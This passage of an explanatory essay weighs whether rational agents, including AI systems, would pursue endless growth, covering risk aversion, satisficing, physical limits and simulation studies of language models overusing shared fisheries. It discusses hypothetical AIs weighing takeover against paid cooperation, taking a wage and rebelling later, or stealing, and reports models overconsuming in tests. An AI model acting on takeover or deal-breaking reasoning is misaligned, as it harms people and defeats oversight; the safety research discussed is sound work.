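The limits rise to about 30% and 27% if the AI also halves the death rate, raising the average lifespan from 100 to 200 years, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra goods do. Jones treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the death of 10% of the population, since each person faces the same chance of dying. He acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse, and treating it as worse would lower the limits.

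Patience has a different effect here than in Ramsey's rule. Without the medical gains, people who care more about the future should accept less risk, because the gamble endangers everything that comes later, and the most they should accept falls towards zero. A patient AI with bounded utility might similarly be eager to expand where it was safe but unwilling to risk much for it. The medical gains reverse the result for people. If they discount the future very little, they should accept a risk of about 90% to live twice as long.

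American Economic Review: Insights published the final version in 2024 as *The AI Dilemma*. In later slides, Jones (2025) repeats the 33% figure for logarithmic utility and suggests that entrepreneurs may not be very averse to risk. If he is right, the people who run AI companies may accept dangers that most of their customers would refuse. In a follow-up, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), he finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk is justified in most of his scenarios, even if people place no value on future generations. These results mean that people with ordinary preferences should sometimes give up growth for safety, though they don't make growth irrational.

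### Whether having enough would stop an AI

The lighthouse AI wouldn't risk its only solar farm to gain a second. But suppose it can build more farms without risk, and each has an independent 1% chance of being put out of action by storms in any year. With one farm, the light has a 99% chance of staying on for the year. A second farm raises this to 99.99%, and a third to 99.9999%. The AI's goal is limited, but each new farm makes it slightly more certain of achieving that goal, so it should keep building if doing so takes nothing else it cares about. Bostrom's agent keeps checking its 32 paperclips for the same reason.

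Satisficing looks like the obvious solution. An AI content with a 99% chance of keeping the light on for a year would need only one farm. For a 99% chance of going a thousand years without a dark year, it would need three, because two would give it only about 90%. For a million years, it would need four. A modest standard can therefore keep an AI's needs small even over a very long future.

That result depends on storms striking each farm separately. A war or an asteroid could destroy all four at once. An AI that worried about this might want defences or farms on other planets.

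Satisficing also allows an AI to stop but gives it no reason to. A plan with four farms meets the standard, and so does one that covers a continent with farms, so a pure satisficer is indifferent between them. It could even hand the lighthouse over to a second AI that maximises the chance of light, which would also meet the standard. How the AI chooses among acceptable plans therefore matters as much as the standard.

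A proposed design called a "quantiliser" picks at random from the better actions a person might plausibly take, so it would very rarely choose to cover a continent. In a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, one participant called training such a system an open problem.

An agent that can reach its best outcome may not be safe either. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study agents that designers score on outcomes instead of actions. They assume there is always a top-ranked outcome, similar to Ramsey's bliss. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent still tends to cause a catastrophe because its designers can't convey enough about what they value. In their example, an untrained robot that behaves randomly would probably fall over, while a superintelligent robot with a randomly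 chosen goal would rearrange the world to achieve it.

The proof is about damage to what the designers value, not about growth. Marklund and colleagues also show that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable results. For an AI that is content with little, such a limit would be a second protection in case its idea of "enough" was wrong.

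### Giving an AI a reason to stop

The lighthouse AI would stop building if it counted expansion as a loss. As with the paperclip checks, a tiny loss would be enough. If each new farm lowered its utility by 0.001 units and the AI cared only about the coming year, it would build a second farm but not a third.

Deciding what the AI should count as a cost is harder. If it counts every change it makes to the world, a cure for malaria will count as a huge cost, because millions of people will live different lives. If it counts only the changes it makes directly, it can avoid the cost by paying a contractor to build the farms. If it wants the world to end up as it would have been without it, it might cure a patient as instructed and then let her die of something else.

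Designers could instead try to give the AI a preference for limited influence, so that it wants people to stay in control of most things and turns down resources it doesn't need. This preference would have to cover the AI's copies and any machines it builds, and outweigh its desire for certainty. It would also have to be about the AI's own influence, because an AI that wanted nobody to expand might have to become very powerful to stop everyone else.

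Expected utility theory allows preferences like these. The difficulty is in describing them precisely and training a machine to have them.

### AIs that would settle for a wage

A less demanding approach is to accept that AI systems will want resources and try to make them prefer a safe, small amount to a risky, enormous one. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) recommends training AIs so that each additional dollar is worth less to them than the one before. Such an AI would take $40 for certain over a 50% chance of $100.

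The paper suggests the utility function $1 - e^{-0.01w}$, where $w$ is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of its future income. Suppose the AI thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe and would be left with nothing if it failed. It also thinks there is a 51% chance that people will keep a promise to pay it for cooperating. An offer of about $394 is enough to make it cooperate, because that amount brings its utility so close to the maximum that the extra percentage point of probability matters more to it than the rest of the universe. If it discounts later payments by 10% a year, the offer equals a wage of about 10 cents a day.

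An AI that valued every dollar equally would want more than half the universe to give up the same attempt. Even an AI ten thousand times less risk-averse than the one in the example would accept about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day.

Forethought argues that an AI could have a preference most people would find strange, such as preferring a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of everything. The AI could think carefully about this preference and keep it, Forethought argues, because it is consistent and nobody could use it to drain the AI's money through a series of trades. If so, a rational agent can turn down a chance at almost unlimited growth for a slightly better chance of a small sum, and being more intelligent wouldn't necessarily change its mind.

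However, the proposal works only while the AI thinks payment is more likely than a successful takeover. An AI that was 99.9% sure of taking over would probably reject the wage, since it could hardly be more confident of being paid. Forethought accepts this and hopes to make deals with earlier, weaker systems, which could reveal that they have the wrong goals or help with safety research. But an AI that expected its chances to improve might take the wage now and rebel later.

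Too much risk aversion would cause a different problem, because an extremely cautious AI would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of getting away with it than work for a 51% chance of $394. A cautious AI might also see a takeover as a way to make the future more predictable. If it wants paperclips and spends its wages on making them, events it can't control might still change how many exist. Forethought calculates that slightly higher pay would outweigh this motive.

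The proposal also leaves the AI wanting more. Forethought says it might be better to create AIs that don't care about acquiring resources, but doubts that developers can, because resources help with almost any goal and training tasks often reward getting them. How fast an AI's consumption would grow depends on its utility function. If its utility were $1 - e^{-0.01c}$, where $c$ is its yearly consumption in dollars, then with a safe return of 5% and a discount rate of 1%, Ramsey's rule would have it increase that consumption by only $4 a year. That is 4% growth at $100 a year, but 0.04% at $10,000. Its consumption would never stop growing, but would eventually grow far more slowly than that of the agent with utility $1 - 1/c$, which also has a ceiling.

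Whether developers can instil such preferences is partly an empirical question. Nobody can safely train an AI on real chances to take over the world, so the caution it learns from small gambles has to carry over to enormous ones. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to choose cautiously when the stakes were low, then offered it gambles with astronomically high stakes. Before training, it chose the safe option, labelled "Cooperate", 2% of the time. After training, it did so about 70% of the time with the best methods and 52% with another. When the researchers adjusted the model's internal activity instead of training it, it chose the safe option 39% of the time.

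This is a large effect, and Zhang and colleagues found similar ones in other small models. But if an AI had an independent 70% chance of choosing the safe option each time, it would choose it ten times in a row less than 3% of the time. The models were also answering questions about gambles, and their answers may not predict what a more capable system would do with a real opportunity. The researchers conclude that the method isn't yet consistent enough to rely on.

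An AI's unwanted desires may be less of a problem if its developers can easily satisfy them. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* considers an AI that mostly wants to help but does careless safety research because it also wants high scores. If its developers simply gave it the scores, it might concentrate on doing the work well. In effect, the AI would have a bliss point that its developers could easily meet. This should work for an AI that wants a high score today, but one that wanted to be certain of high scores forever would have the same reason to expand as the lighthouse keeper with its solar farms. Redwood Research says developers should first try to avoid creating such desires.

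## Whether physical limits make endless growth irrational

Even if physics rules out endless growth, pursuing growth now can still be rational, contrary to what critics of growth often argue. The choice depends on what an agent wants and what else it could do. People reasonably start jigsaw puzzles knowing that they will finish them. The timing of the limit still matters, because an agent that could grow safely for ten thousand years faces a different choice from one that would ruin its own planet in four hundred.

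### How much heat the Earth can take

Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat. The Earth can lose that heat only by radiating it into space, and to radiate more it has to get hotter. In *Limits to economic growth* (2022), Murphy calculates what would happen if energy use kept growing by 2.3% a year. That is close to the historical rate, and it multiplies energy use by ten every century. In simplified notation, the Earth's average surface temperature in kelvins would be

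$$T = \left(\frac{F(1-a) + p\,e^{rt}}{4\sigma}\right)^{1/4} + 33$$

- $F$ is the sunlight reaching the Earth, 1,360 watts per square metre.
- $a$ is the fraction that the Earth reflects, about 0.29.
- $p$ is human energy use in 2000, about 0.1 watts per square metre when measured over the same area as the sunlight.
- $r$ is the growth rate and $t$ is the number of years since 2000.
- $\sigma$ is a physical constant that relates temperature to radiation.
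- The 33 is a fixed allowance for greenhouse gases.

Waste heat alone would warm the surface by less than 0.1°C after one century, about 0.7°C after two, 6 or 7°C after three, and about 50°C after four. The surface would reach the boiling point of water soon afterwards.

Murphy wants to show that a growth rate that seems modest leads to absurd results within a few centuries. He says he is not predicting these results. He expects growth in energy use to end much sooner, as the population levels off and fossil fuels run short.

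Finding more energy would not delay the limits for long. Resilience's *Galactic-scale energy* (2011), a reprint of an earlier blog post by Murphy, starts from energy use of 12 terawatts (trillion watts) and the same growth rate. Solar panels with 20% efficiency covering all the world's land would meet demand for 275 years. Panels with 100% efficiency would meet it for 400 years if they covered the oceans as well, and for 1,350 years if they surrounded the Sun. After 2,450 years, people would need the output of every star in the Milky Way. Nuclear fusion on Earth would not avoid the problem, because Earth is much smaller than the Sun and its surface would have to be hotter to give off the same power.

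In *Waste Heat and Habitability*, Balbi and Lingam (2024) asked how long an Earth-like planet could stay habitable while its inhabitants' energy use grew exponentially. They assume that waste heat roughly equals the energy used, and that the planet's sunlight and reflectivity stay the same. They use two warming thresholds. Warming of 6°C might be enough to cause a global collapse of biodiversity if it happened quickly, and warming of 42°C could eventually cause the planet to lose much of its water. They conclude that if energy use grew by about 1% a year, habitable conditions would end within roughly 1,000 years of the start of exponential growth, which for humans was around 1800.

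Human energy use has grown faster than 1% a year since then. Starting from today's level, their formula gives about 630 years to the lower threshold and 840 to the higher one at 1% growth, or about 315 and 420 years at 2%. Cutting waste heat to a tenth would add only about 230 years at 1% growth. Solar power adds less heat than nuclear power or fossil fuels, because much of the sunlight would have warmed the Earth anyway, but the planet receives a limited amount of sunlight.

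The dates depend heavily on the growth rate. Abbot and Malani (2025), in *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth*, calculate that if the population stopped growing while income per person and energy efficiency kept rising at recent rates, energy use would grow by only 0.53% a year. The Earth would then stay habitable for another 1,500 to 2,000 years. In a more detailed model, a small change in how quickly new ideas become harder to find can determine whether growth reaches that limit in less than 200 years or never reaches it.

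Abbot and Malani take "never" to mean "not for at least a thousand years", since nobody can forecast an economy further ahead than that. They add that the heat limit doesn't apply to industry in space. Waste heat therefore puts a firm limit on energy use on one planet, but it doesn't limit GDP or what an agent could acquire elsewhere.

### Atoms and the speed of light

In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky considers whether growth could continue if the economy could use the whole galaxy. If the world economy grew by 2% a year for another 8,200 years, it would be about $3 \times 10^{70}$ times its present size. Karnofsky estimates that the Milky Way contains fewer than $10^{70}$ atoms, even using a high figure for its mass and treating all of it as hydrogen, the lightest element. Nobody could leave the galaxy in that time without travelling much faster than light, so each atom would have to support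 several economies as big as today's.

He can imagine a technology that would do this, but he wouldn't bet on it. With faster growth, the problem would arrive sooner. An economy that doubled every year, as some people think advanced AI would make possible, would reach a similar size in about 250 years, and one that doubled every month would do so in about 20 years.

Growth may also slow for economic reasons long before it reaches a physical limit. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) cites a finding that American research productivity halves every 13 years, so the country has to double its research effort that often to maintain steady growth. According to the article, AI will probably speed growth up for a while, but world GDP is unlikely ever to grow by 30% a year for long.

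Expanding beyond the galaxy would not sustain exponential growth. After spreading at speed $v$ for $t$ years, an agent reaches a sphere of volume $\frac{4}{3}\pi(vt)^3$, so if matter is evenly distributed, the agent's resources grow only with the cube of time. A better engine could raise $v$, though never above the speed of light, and growth would still be cubic.

Between years 1,000 and 2,000 of such an expansion, the agent's resources would grow eightfold, but 2% annual growth would require them to grow about 400-million-fold. A lower growth rate only postpones the shortfall. Between years 10,000 and 20,000, the resources would again grow eightfold, but even 0.1% annual growth would require a 22,000-fold increase.

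Real expansion would be less regular. In a footnote, Bostrom suggests that the amount gained each year would grow with the square of time where matter is spread evenly, but only in proportion to time while the agent was filling the flat disc of the Milky Way. It would jump whenever the agent reached a new group of stars or galaxies. Eventually the accelerating expansion of the universe would carry all remaining galaxies out of reach, so even the agent Bostrom describes as seeking unlimited resources would have no more to acquire.

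### Why a discounting agent might still expand

An agent that discounts the future could continue to find such slow growth worthwhile, as Bostrom explains in another footnote. Discounting reduces the present value of resources the agent would gain in the distant future, but it reduces the present value of what the agent would give up to acquire them by the same factor.

Suppose a self-copying probe takes 1 unit of resources to build and brings in 10 units a century later. At a discount rate of 1% a year, the 10 units are worth about 3.7 at launch, so the agent should launch the probe. For a probe launched in a million years, the resources it uses and the resources it brings in are both worth almost nothing today, but the return is still worth about 3.7 times the resources used, so the agent should plan to launch that probe too. At a discount rate of 3%, the 10 units are worth only about 0.5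 at launch, so the agent should never launch a probe.

This works only if the agent can use the new resources where it finds them. If it had to ship everything home, the wait would grow with the distance. At a 1% discount rate, a tenfold return is worth waiting at most 231 years for, which limits a round trip at the speed of light to about 116 light years each way. Bostrom's AI that harvests the cosmos only to protect its home planet might therefore stop expanding early, unless it was extremely patient or distant defences were useful where they stood.

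### Growth in value without growth in materials

Many economists accept the arithmetic. The economics blog Noahpinion pokes fun at Murphy's account of out-arguing an economist over dinner, but agrees that waste heat and limited energy mean exponential growth can't continue forever. The disagreement is mostly about whether GDP growth requires increasing amounts of energy and materials.

The economist Bryan Caplan objected on Econlib (2009) that "Economics is about value, not matter." He asked why an economy couldn't grow by 1% or even 10% a year forever inside simulations if people came to accept vivid virtual goods in place of physical ones. Pueyo, a supporter of degrowth, also thinks that GDP could in principle keep rising without greater use of materials and energy, for instance through trade in online services, but doubts that people would benefit.

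So far, the world economy has used less energy and less of most materials per dollar of output, but more of all of them in total. According to Abbot and Malani's figures, world GDP grew by about 3.3% a year between 1965 and 2020, while energy use grew by 2.1%. Output per unit of energy rose by about 1.2% a year, but total energy use still tripled. Use of all 18 resources in their data has increased since about 1960. Land use rose by about 4%, copper use about fivefold and aluminium use about fourteenfold.

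These are world totals, so imports can't distort them. A single country can seem to decouple by closing its factories and buying the same goods from abroad, and Murphy cites a study that found this explained much of Switzerland's apparent progress.

The past doesn't rule out economic growth on constant throughput. If energy efficiency kept improving by 1.2% a year and the population stayed the same, income per person could grow at the same rate with no increase in energy use. But Murphy points out that efficiency has limits. Electric motors are already 80–90% efficient, and LED lamps give about a third of the light theoretically possible. At 1.2% a year, lamps would reach their limit in about 92 years. After that, growth would have to come from people buying different things.

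Murphy also doubts that the economy could keep growing indefinitely after physical throughput stops growing. If physical goods made up half the economy at that point, and the economy kept growing tenfold every century, they would make up only 5% of it after 100 years and 0.5% after 200. Food and energy would become almost free relative to income. Murphy thinks this is absurd, because someone could buy up the entire supply and raise the price. He concludes that physical goods must keep some minimum share of the economy, and that growth must stop once they reach it.

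The minimum share is plausible, but it wouldn't stop growth. Suppose people always spend a quarter of their income on a fixed supply of physical goods, such as food, while the supply of lessons, songs and games grows by 2% a year. Food would keep getting more expensive relative to songs. But statisticians calculate GDP growth by weighting the growth in each quantity by its share of spending, so GDP would still rise by 1.5% a year. Growth would end only if the supply of lessons, songs and games also reached a limit.

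### How much value an atom can hold

Hanson argues that physical limits would make endless growth irrational. In *Limits To Growth*, a reply to Caplan on Overcoming Bias, he imagines an economy that continues to double every 15 years. After 10,000 years it would be $10^{200}$ times its present size. There are about $10^{70}$ atoms within a million light years, so each would have to support $10^{140}$ people at today's standard of living, or one person living $10^{140}$ times as well. Hanson thinks an atom could not physically support that many lives, even with quantum computers.

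Hanson uses a gamble to show why a single life couldn't be that good. Suppose a person lives at subsistence level, and their utility is the square root of their living standard, with subsistence counting as 1. Today's average income is about 20 times subsistence, which gives a utility of about 4.5. A living standard of $10^{140}$ gives a utility of $10^{70}$. The person can either accept a guaranteed rise to today's average or roll 69 ten-sided dice and receive the fantastic life only if every die shows a 1. The gamble has an expected utility of about 11, nearly all of it from a chance of one in $10^{69}$, so the person should choose it over the guaranteed rise. Hanson says no experience is so enjoyable that people would make this choice.

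Caplan answered that a person who was a god in their own virtual world might have an infinitely high standard of living. Hanson seems right to doubt that anyone would give up half their income for an arbitrarily small chance of such a life. But GDP links together many small yearly changes rather than measuring how much people would risk for a better life, so in principle it could rise by a factor that would make no sense as a measure of happiness.

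Physics limits even what an economy can supply through simulations, because simulations run on computers, and a fixed amount of matter and energy can do only so much computing. That matter and energy can also be arranged in only a finite number of distinguishable ways. For an agent with fixed tastes, at least one of those arrangements is the best, and once the agent has reached it, it can do better only with more resources.

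Hanson's argument covers creatures that value things roughly as people do, and he concedes that someone might design creatures with stranger values. An AI might, for example, value a memory by the number of different states the memory could be in. One extra bit doubles that number, so adding one bit every 35 years would give the AI 2% annual growth in what it values. Even this AI would have to stop when it ran out of matter for new bits, and nobody else would pay twice as much for its memory after each added bit, so GDP wouldn't grow with it.

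### The owner who sells the herd

These arguments make a strong case that exponential growth in energy use must end, and a good case that human living standards can't rise exponentially forever. They don't establish that an agent should stop pursuing growth now, or even that it should avoid destroying something it could have used forever.

In *Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species*, the mathematician Colin Clark (1973) found that an owner who wants the most profit from animals that people hunt or fish may do best by harvesting a species to extinction. The result is surprising because Clark's owner, unlike competing fishing crews, could leave the animals alone and still have them next year. Swanson (1994), in *The Economics of Extinction Revisited and Revised*, writes that Clark's work became the framework for most later analysis of the subject.

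Suppose a herd is worth 1,000 and grows by 3% a year. The owner can sell the increase, worth 30, every year forever. At a discount rate of $d$, that income has a present value of $30/d$.

| Discount rate | Value of keeping the herd | Value of selling it all now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 600 | 1,000 | Sell |
| 3% | 1,000 | 1,000 | Either |
| 2% | 1,500 | 1,000 | Keep |

Suppose a herd can be sold for 1,000 or kept for an income of 30 a year. An owner with a discount rate of 5% should sell every animal, knowing that there will never be another. Even a patient owner might do this. If a bank pays 5%, the owner can deposit the 1,000 and collect 50 a year forever, because the money grows faster than the herd.

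A high discount rate leads to extinction only if the owner can also catch the last animals at a profit, and the last few whales in an ocean may be too hard to find. Rising prices can also save the herd. If the price of an animal rose by 3% a year as the species became rarer, the herd's total return would be about 6%, more than the bank pays. An owner who valued having the animals around at more than 20 a year would also do better to keep the herd, even at a 5% discount rate.

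An AI that controlled the whole Earth would have nobody to sell it to, but it could make a similar exchange by turning forests and farmland into machines. If the machines grew faster than the forests and the AI valued the forests only for what they produced, it would have the same reason to use them up as an owner has to sell a herd and bank the money. That reasoning is risky for a whole planet, though, because one owner can live on the interest, but if everyone sells their herds, forests and fisheries, the businesses that pay the interest may fail too.

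### Growing until the limit

In *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, Karnofsky anticipates a reply to his argument: "Call me in a few thousand years I guess?" That is often a sensible reply for an agent deciding what to do this century. If growth is useful now and the agent can stop when it reaches the limit, the limit is no reason to stop early.

The weight an agent gives a distant disaster depends on its discount rate. At an annual rate of 0.1%, a loss of 1 million units in 400 years counts as about 670,000 units today. At 2% it counts as about 360, and at 5% as less than a hundredth of a unit. An impatient agent could therefore know that its growth would make the planet uninhabitable and still spend almost nothing to prevent it.

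A patient agent would have to be careful about when to stop growing. If its energy use grew by 2.3% a year, it would be using only a tenth of the maximum a century before reaching that limit, and about 80% ten years before. Growing close to a limit is more dangerous when the damage appears late. Murphy describes *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report that modelled population, industry, resources and pollution. In most of its scenarios, the damage appeared too late for people to respond, and the economy grew past a sustainable level and collapsed before 2100. An agent that wanted to last should slow down well before a limit of that kind.

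A rational agent could therefore know that growth must end and keep growing until then. If it cares about the distant future, physical limits are a strong reason to control where and how fast it grows, especially if its mistakes would be irreversible, but a much weaker reason to give up growth that is safe and useful.

### An agent that doesn't need the biosphere

Rapid warming of 6°C could be a disaster for people even though the planet would still have oceans. A machine might not need crops, fresh water or cool air. Computer chips can run at temperatures that would kill a person. Pueyo also expects sufficiently advanced technology to copy the useful properties of plants and animals, which would let an economy replace species it had wiped out.

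Warming would still affect machines by making heat engines less efficient. An engine that takes in heat at 600 kelvins can turn at most 52% of it into work at the Earth's present average temperature, but only 45% after 42°C of warming. An AI would also share our limits while it relied on human workers to run its power stations, and one that valued people or wildlife would have a reason to respect those limits even if it didn't need either to survive.

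An AI with no such ties could grow more, but on Earth this would not give it much more time. By Balbi and Lingam's formula, an agent that could tolerate 42°C of warming could use about eight times as much energy as one that could tolerate only 6°C. If energy use grew 2% a year, it would reach the higher limit a little over a century after the lower one.

Leaving the Earth would make much more difference. Balbi and Lingam suggest that a technological species could move its most energy-hungry industries to lifeless worlds, where extra heat would do little harm. Machines could go more easily than people, since they wouldn't need a breathable atmosphere. But Balbi and Lingam give a conventional estimate of about 100,000 years to reach the nearest stars with chemical rockets, a hundred times as long as the Earth could take the heat of 1% growth. An AI that kept expanding on Earth in the meantime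 would make the planet unlivable for humans long before the heat forced the AI to stop.

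## How present AI systems treat growth, limits and enough

In theory, a rational agent could expand forever or stop early. Researchers have tested what existing AI systems do when their goal calls for stopping by putting language models in charge of simulated meals, potato fields, fisheries and power reserves, where taking too much usually makes the result worse. These experiments are evidence about the habits models picked up in training and how well they pursue goals people give them. They can't show what a far more capable agent would choose after thinking about its goals, because the researchers set the goals and many of the models are small.

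### Eating past the target

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, on four simple games. Each model played each game ten times, for 100 steps each time. At every step, the model read a few numbers, replied with an amount to consume or harvest, and received a reward.

In two of the games, the model has to keep a level inside an imaginary body close to a target, as a real body does with its temperature. The reward is highest in a narrow band around the target and falls as the level moves away in either direction. Eating raises the level, and random changes push it up or down. A model that has eaten too much can only stop eating and wait. One game has a single level, and the other has two independent levels, A and B, each with a target of 100 and an unlimited supply of food.

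Both models managed a single level well. With two levels, they often acted sensibly at first, then pushed one far above its target, sometimes neglecting the other. In one trial, GPT-4o mini consumed 15 units for B at step 31, which left B 309 units above its target. It then consumed 20, 25, 30 and 35 units, and kept increasing the amount by five, with a few interruptions. At step 99 it consumed 325 units, and B was almost 11,000 units above its target.

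Pihlakas and Kuriakose don't report how often each model failed, because they wanted to illustrate the failures rather than rank the models. The numbering of their examples suggests that GPT-4o mini failed in at least nine of its ten trials with two levels, though some failures were much milder than this one.

Another game has no target. At each step, the model can harvest up to ten units, divided between two resources. Each extra unit always adds to the reward, but adds less as that resource's total grows, so the model earns most by keeping the two totals about equal. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku began with fairly even harvests, then shifted towards the first resource until it was taking ten units of that and none of the second. It finished with 1,076 units of the first and 154 of the second. If the reward for each resource were the logarithm of its total, another unit of the second would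 by then have been worth about seven times as much as another unit of the first.

Both models did better when told that balancing the totals was beneficial, but GPT-4o mini still ended one of these trials with 125 units of one resource and 1,105 of the other.

In the remaining game, the model harvests potatoes from a field that regrows faster when more potatoes remain. Claude 3.5 Haiku harvested too many and slowed the regrowth, though it never emptied the field. GPT-4o mini let the field fill up and then harvested too few. In one trial, after the field had reached its maximum of 20 potatoes, it was still taking only two, three or four at a time.

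### Wanting more or repeating itself

Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that language models appear able to balance several limited goals but still have an underlying tendency to maximise one quantity without limit. They connect this tendency to reinforcement learning, which trains a system to act in ways that earn more reward. Unless the reward penalises excess, more is better, and a model might fall back on that assumption when confused.

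They also offer a less alarming explanation, which they call self-imitation. After dozens of steps, much of the text a model is continuing is its own earlier moves, so it may continue their pattern and stop responding to the state of the game. They think this could partly explain the runaway eating but say their results don't establish the mechanism.

The models' moves fit self-imitation better than a desire for more. GPT-4o mini's meals of 15, 20, 25 and 30 units look like counting in fives. Claude 3.5 Haiku's harvests went from five of each resource to six and four, then seven and three, and so on. In another trial, GPT-4o mini was more than 200 units above its target for B when it consumed 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4 and 3 units in successive steps. A model that wanted as much as possible wouldn't have counted down, and one trying to return to the target would have consumed nothing. In the potato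 game, the model that ate 325 units in one step left a full field mostly unharvested, which also counts against a general urge to maximise.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) offers further support. Models managed a hedge fund in a stock-trading simulation, with instructions to maximise its profits. Recent models mostly kept to that goal even under pressure to abandon it. But when the researchers gave them a record of a weaker model drifting away from the goal, they often drifted too and failed to correct themselves. Models could plausibly copy their own past mistakes in the same way.

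Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by waiting until a model was overeating, deleting its record of past moves, and letting it continue from the same levels. Pihlakas and Kuriakose note that a model doesn't strictly need this record to play these games. If the model stopped eating at once, it had probably been copying its earlier moves. If it carried on, a bias towards more would seem more likely.

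Either way, GPT-4o mini's reward got worse the more it overate, so a rational agent that cared about the reward would have stopped. The model therefore wasn't behaving like Omohundro's chess robot. The failure could still do damage outside a game, because a purchasing system that ordered five more pallets every day would fill its warehouse even if it had no goal of accumulating stock.

### How training could teach excess

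O'Neill and colleagues expect AI to inherit the goal of growth from the economy in which it is trained. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that training could also encourage excess through the way it combines several scores into one.

Suppose a developer rates answers for helpfulness and for safety, and adds the two ratings. An answer with 10 for helpfulness and 0 for safety gets the same total as one with 5 for each. If points for helpfulness are a little easier to gain, the system scores highest by pursuing helpfulness alone. Now suppose the developer adds the square roots of the ratings instead. The lopsided answer gets about 3.2 and the balanced one about 4.5, so the system scores higher by balancing the two.

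Pihlakas and Kuriakose cite a 2022 Anthropic paper that combined helpfulness and harmlessness by simple weighting, and they ask why developers don't use curved scores like the square root. They haven't shown that this weighting caused the failures in their games, and developers may have changed their methods since 2022. But the suggestion matters for the dispute about projection because, if it is right, a model could learn to push one number up at the expense of everything else without ever reading praise of capitalism. Even a society that had given up GDP growth could train such a model if its engineers combined scores this way.

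It would also be easier to fix than a whole economy. Developers could use scores that level off, or fall when there is too much of something, and then see whether models trained on them handled the two-level game better.

### Sharing a lake

A model that can manage its own supply may still deplete one it shares. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) presents GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of a model share a resource for up to 12 months. In one version, they fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month they privately choose how much to catch, see what the others caught, and then talk. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit. If fewer than five tons are left, the fish population collapses.

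Starting with a full lake, the group can catch 50 tons every month, or ten tons each. If they catch 15 tons each, only 25 tons remain, which double to 50. From then on, the group can catch only 25 tons a month without a further decline. The other two versions use the same arithmetic. In one, shepherds decide how many sheep to put on a shared pasture, and in the other, factory owners decide how much to produce beside a river their factories pollute.

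Piatti and colleagues tried to write instructions that encouraged neither greed nor cooperation. They tested 15 models, running each version five times. GPT-4o did best, keeping the resource going for the full year in 53% of its runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus at 47% and GPT-4-turbo at 40%. Most of the models never kept it going for the full year, and typically destroyed it within the first two months.

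Poor foresight seems to explain much of this. In separate tests, Piatti and colleagues asked the models to predict how the resource would change and to work out a sustainable catch. Models that did well on these tests kept the resource going for longer. Conversation helped too. When four of the more successful models couldn't talk, they overused the resource by 22%. When they could talk, they mostly negotiated, and they often agreed on limits at or below the sustainable level.

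Piatti and colleagues also tried a reminder based on the moral question "What if everybody does that?" They added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount. Groups with the reminder survived four months longer on average. Some of that improvement may have come from being told the sustainable amount, which many agents had trouble calculating, rather than from moral reasoning.

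In another experiment, four copies of GPT-4o had three months to settle into a routine before a fifth arrived with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore everyone else's welfare. Its arrival reduced the survival rate from 53% to 33%. In one run that went well, the newcomer began with large catches but cut them after talking to the others.

### The model that emptied the lake

In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated the fishing experiment with eight of the original models. They had only enough computing time for three runs of each set-up, but the same models succeeded and failed as before. They also tested newer models, including DeepSeek-V3, which caught over 119 of the 120 tons per agent that the lake could sustainably provide in a year.

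GPT-4o mini, which had overeaten in BioBlue, emptied the lake in the first month. Each of the five copies caught 20 tons, a fifth of the fish. When Curvo and colleagues added the reminder about everyone taking too much, each copy caught the ideal ten tons a month and finished the year with 120 tons, six times as much. An agent that wanted as many fish as possible would have preferred that outcome from the start. The equal split looks more like a mistaken idea of fairness than a desire for endless growth.

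Curvo and colleagues also tested a reversed version of the fishing game, in which agents shared a house and had to remove rubbish before it made the house unlivable. The mathematics was equivalent, and a selfish agent could have left the work to its housemates, but most models lasted the full year, including several that had destroyed the lake. They suggest that the models, like people, try harder to avoid losses than to make gains. They also noticed the agents discussing rotas, which the models may have learned from writing about household chores. If behaviour changes this much between equivalent games, a good result in one is weak evidence of how a model would treat a forest or a budget.

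Groups can also correct their members. When four copies of DeepSeek-V3 fished with one copy of GPT-4o mini, the smaller model took 20 tons in the first month. A DeepSeek agent pointed out the danger and proposed ten tons each, and GPT-4o mini agreed to cut back if the others did the same. These groups survived all 12 months. With four copies of GPT-4o mini and one of DeepSeek-V3, the fish stock usually collapsed before conversation could help.

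### When there isn't enough for everyone

The problem persists in more recent models. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, tested eight of them, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Mistral Large 3, in a harder version of the fishery. Each of the five agents needed seven units of fish per round and dropped out permanently if its catch and savings couldn't cover that. In some runs, the agents could also write laws as short computer programs, vote on them and have the simulation enforce them.

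Rehm ran the experiment with three lakes and counted how often the group completed all 12 rounds without anyone starving.

| Lake | Sustainable catch per round by the end | Needs of five agents | Success without laws | Success with laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful | 50 | 35 | 52.5% | 75% |
| Tight | 32.5 | 35 | 5% | 5% |
| Too small | 28 | 35 | 0% | 2.5% |

Even when fish were plentiful, the groups without laws failed almost half the time. Laws seemed to help in that case, but the improvement was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for making six comparisons. When fish were scarce, laws made little difference.

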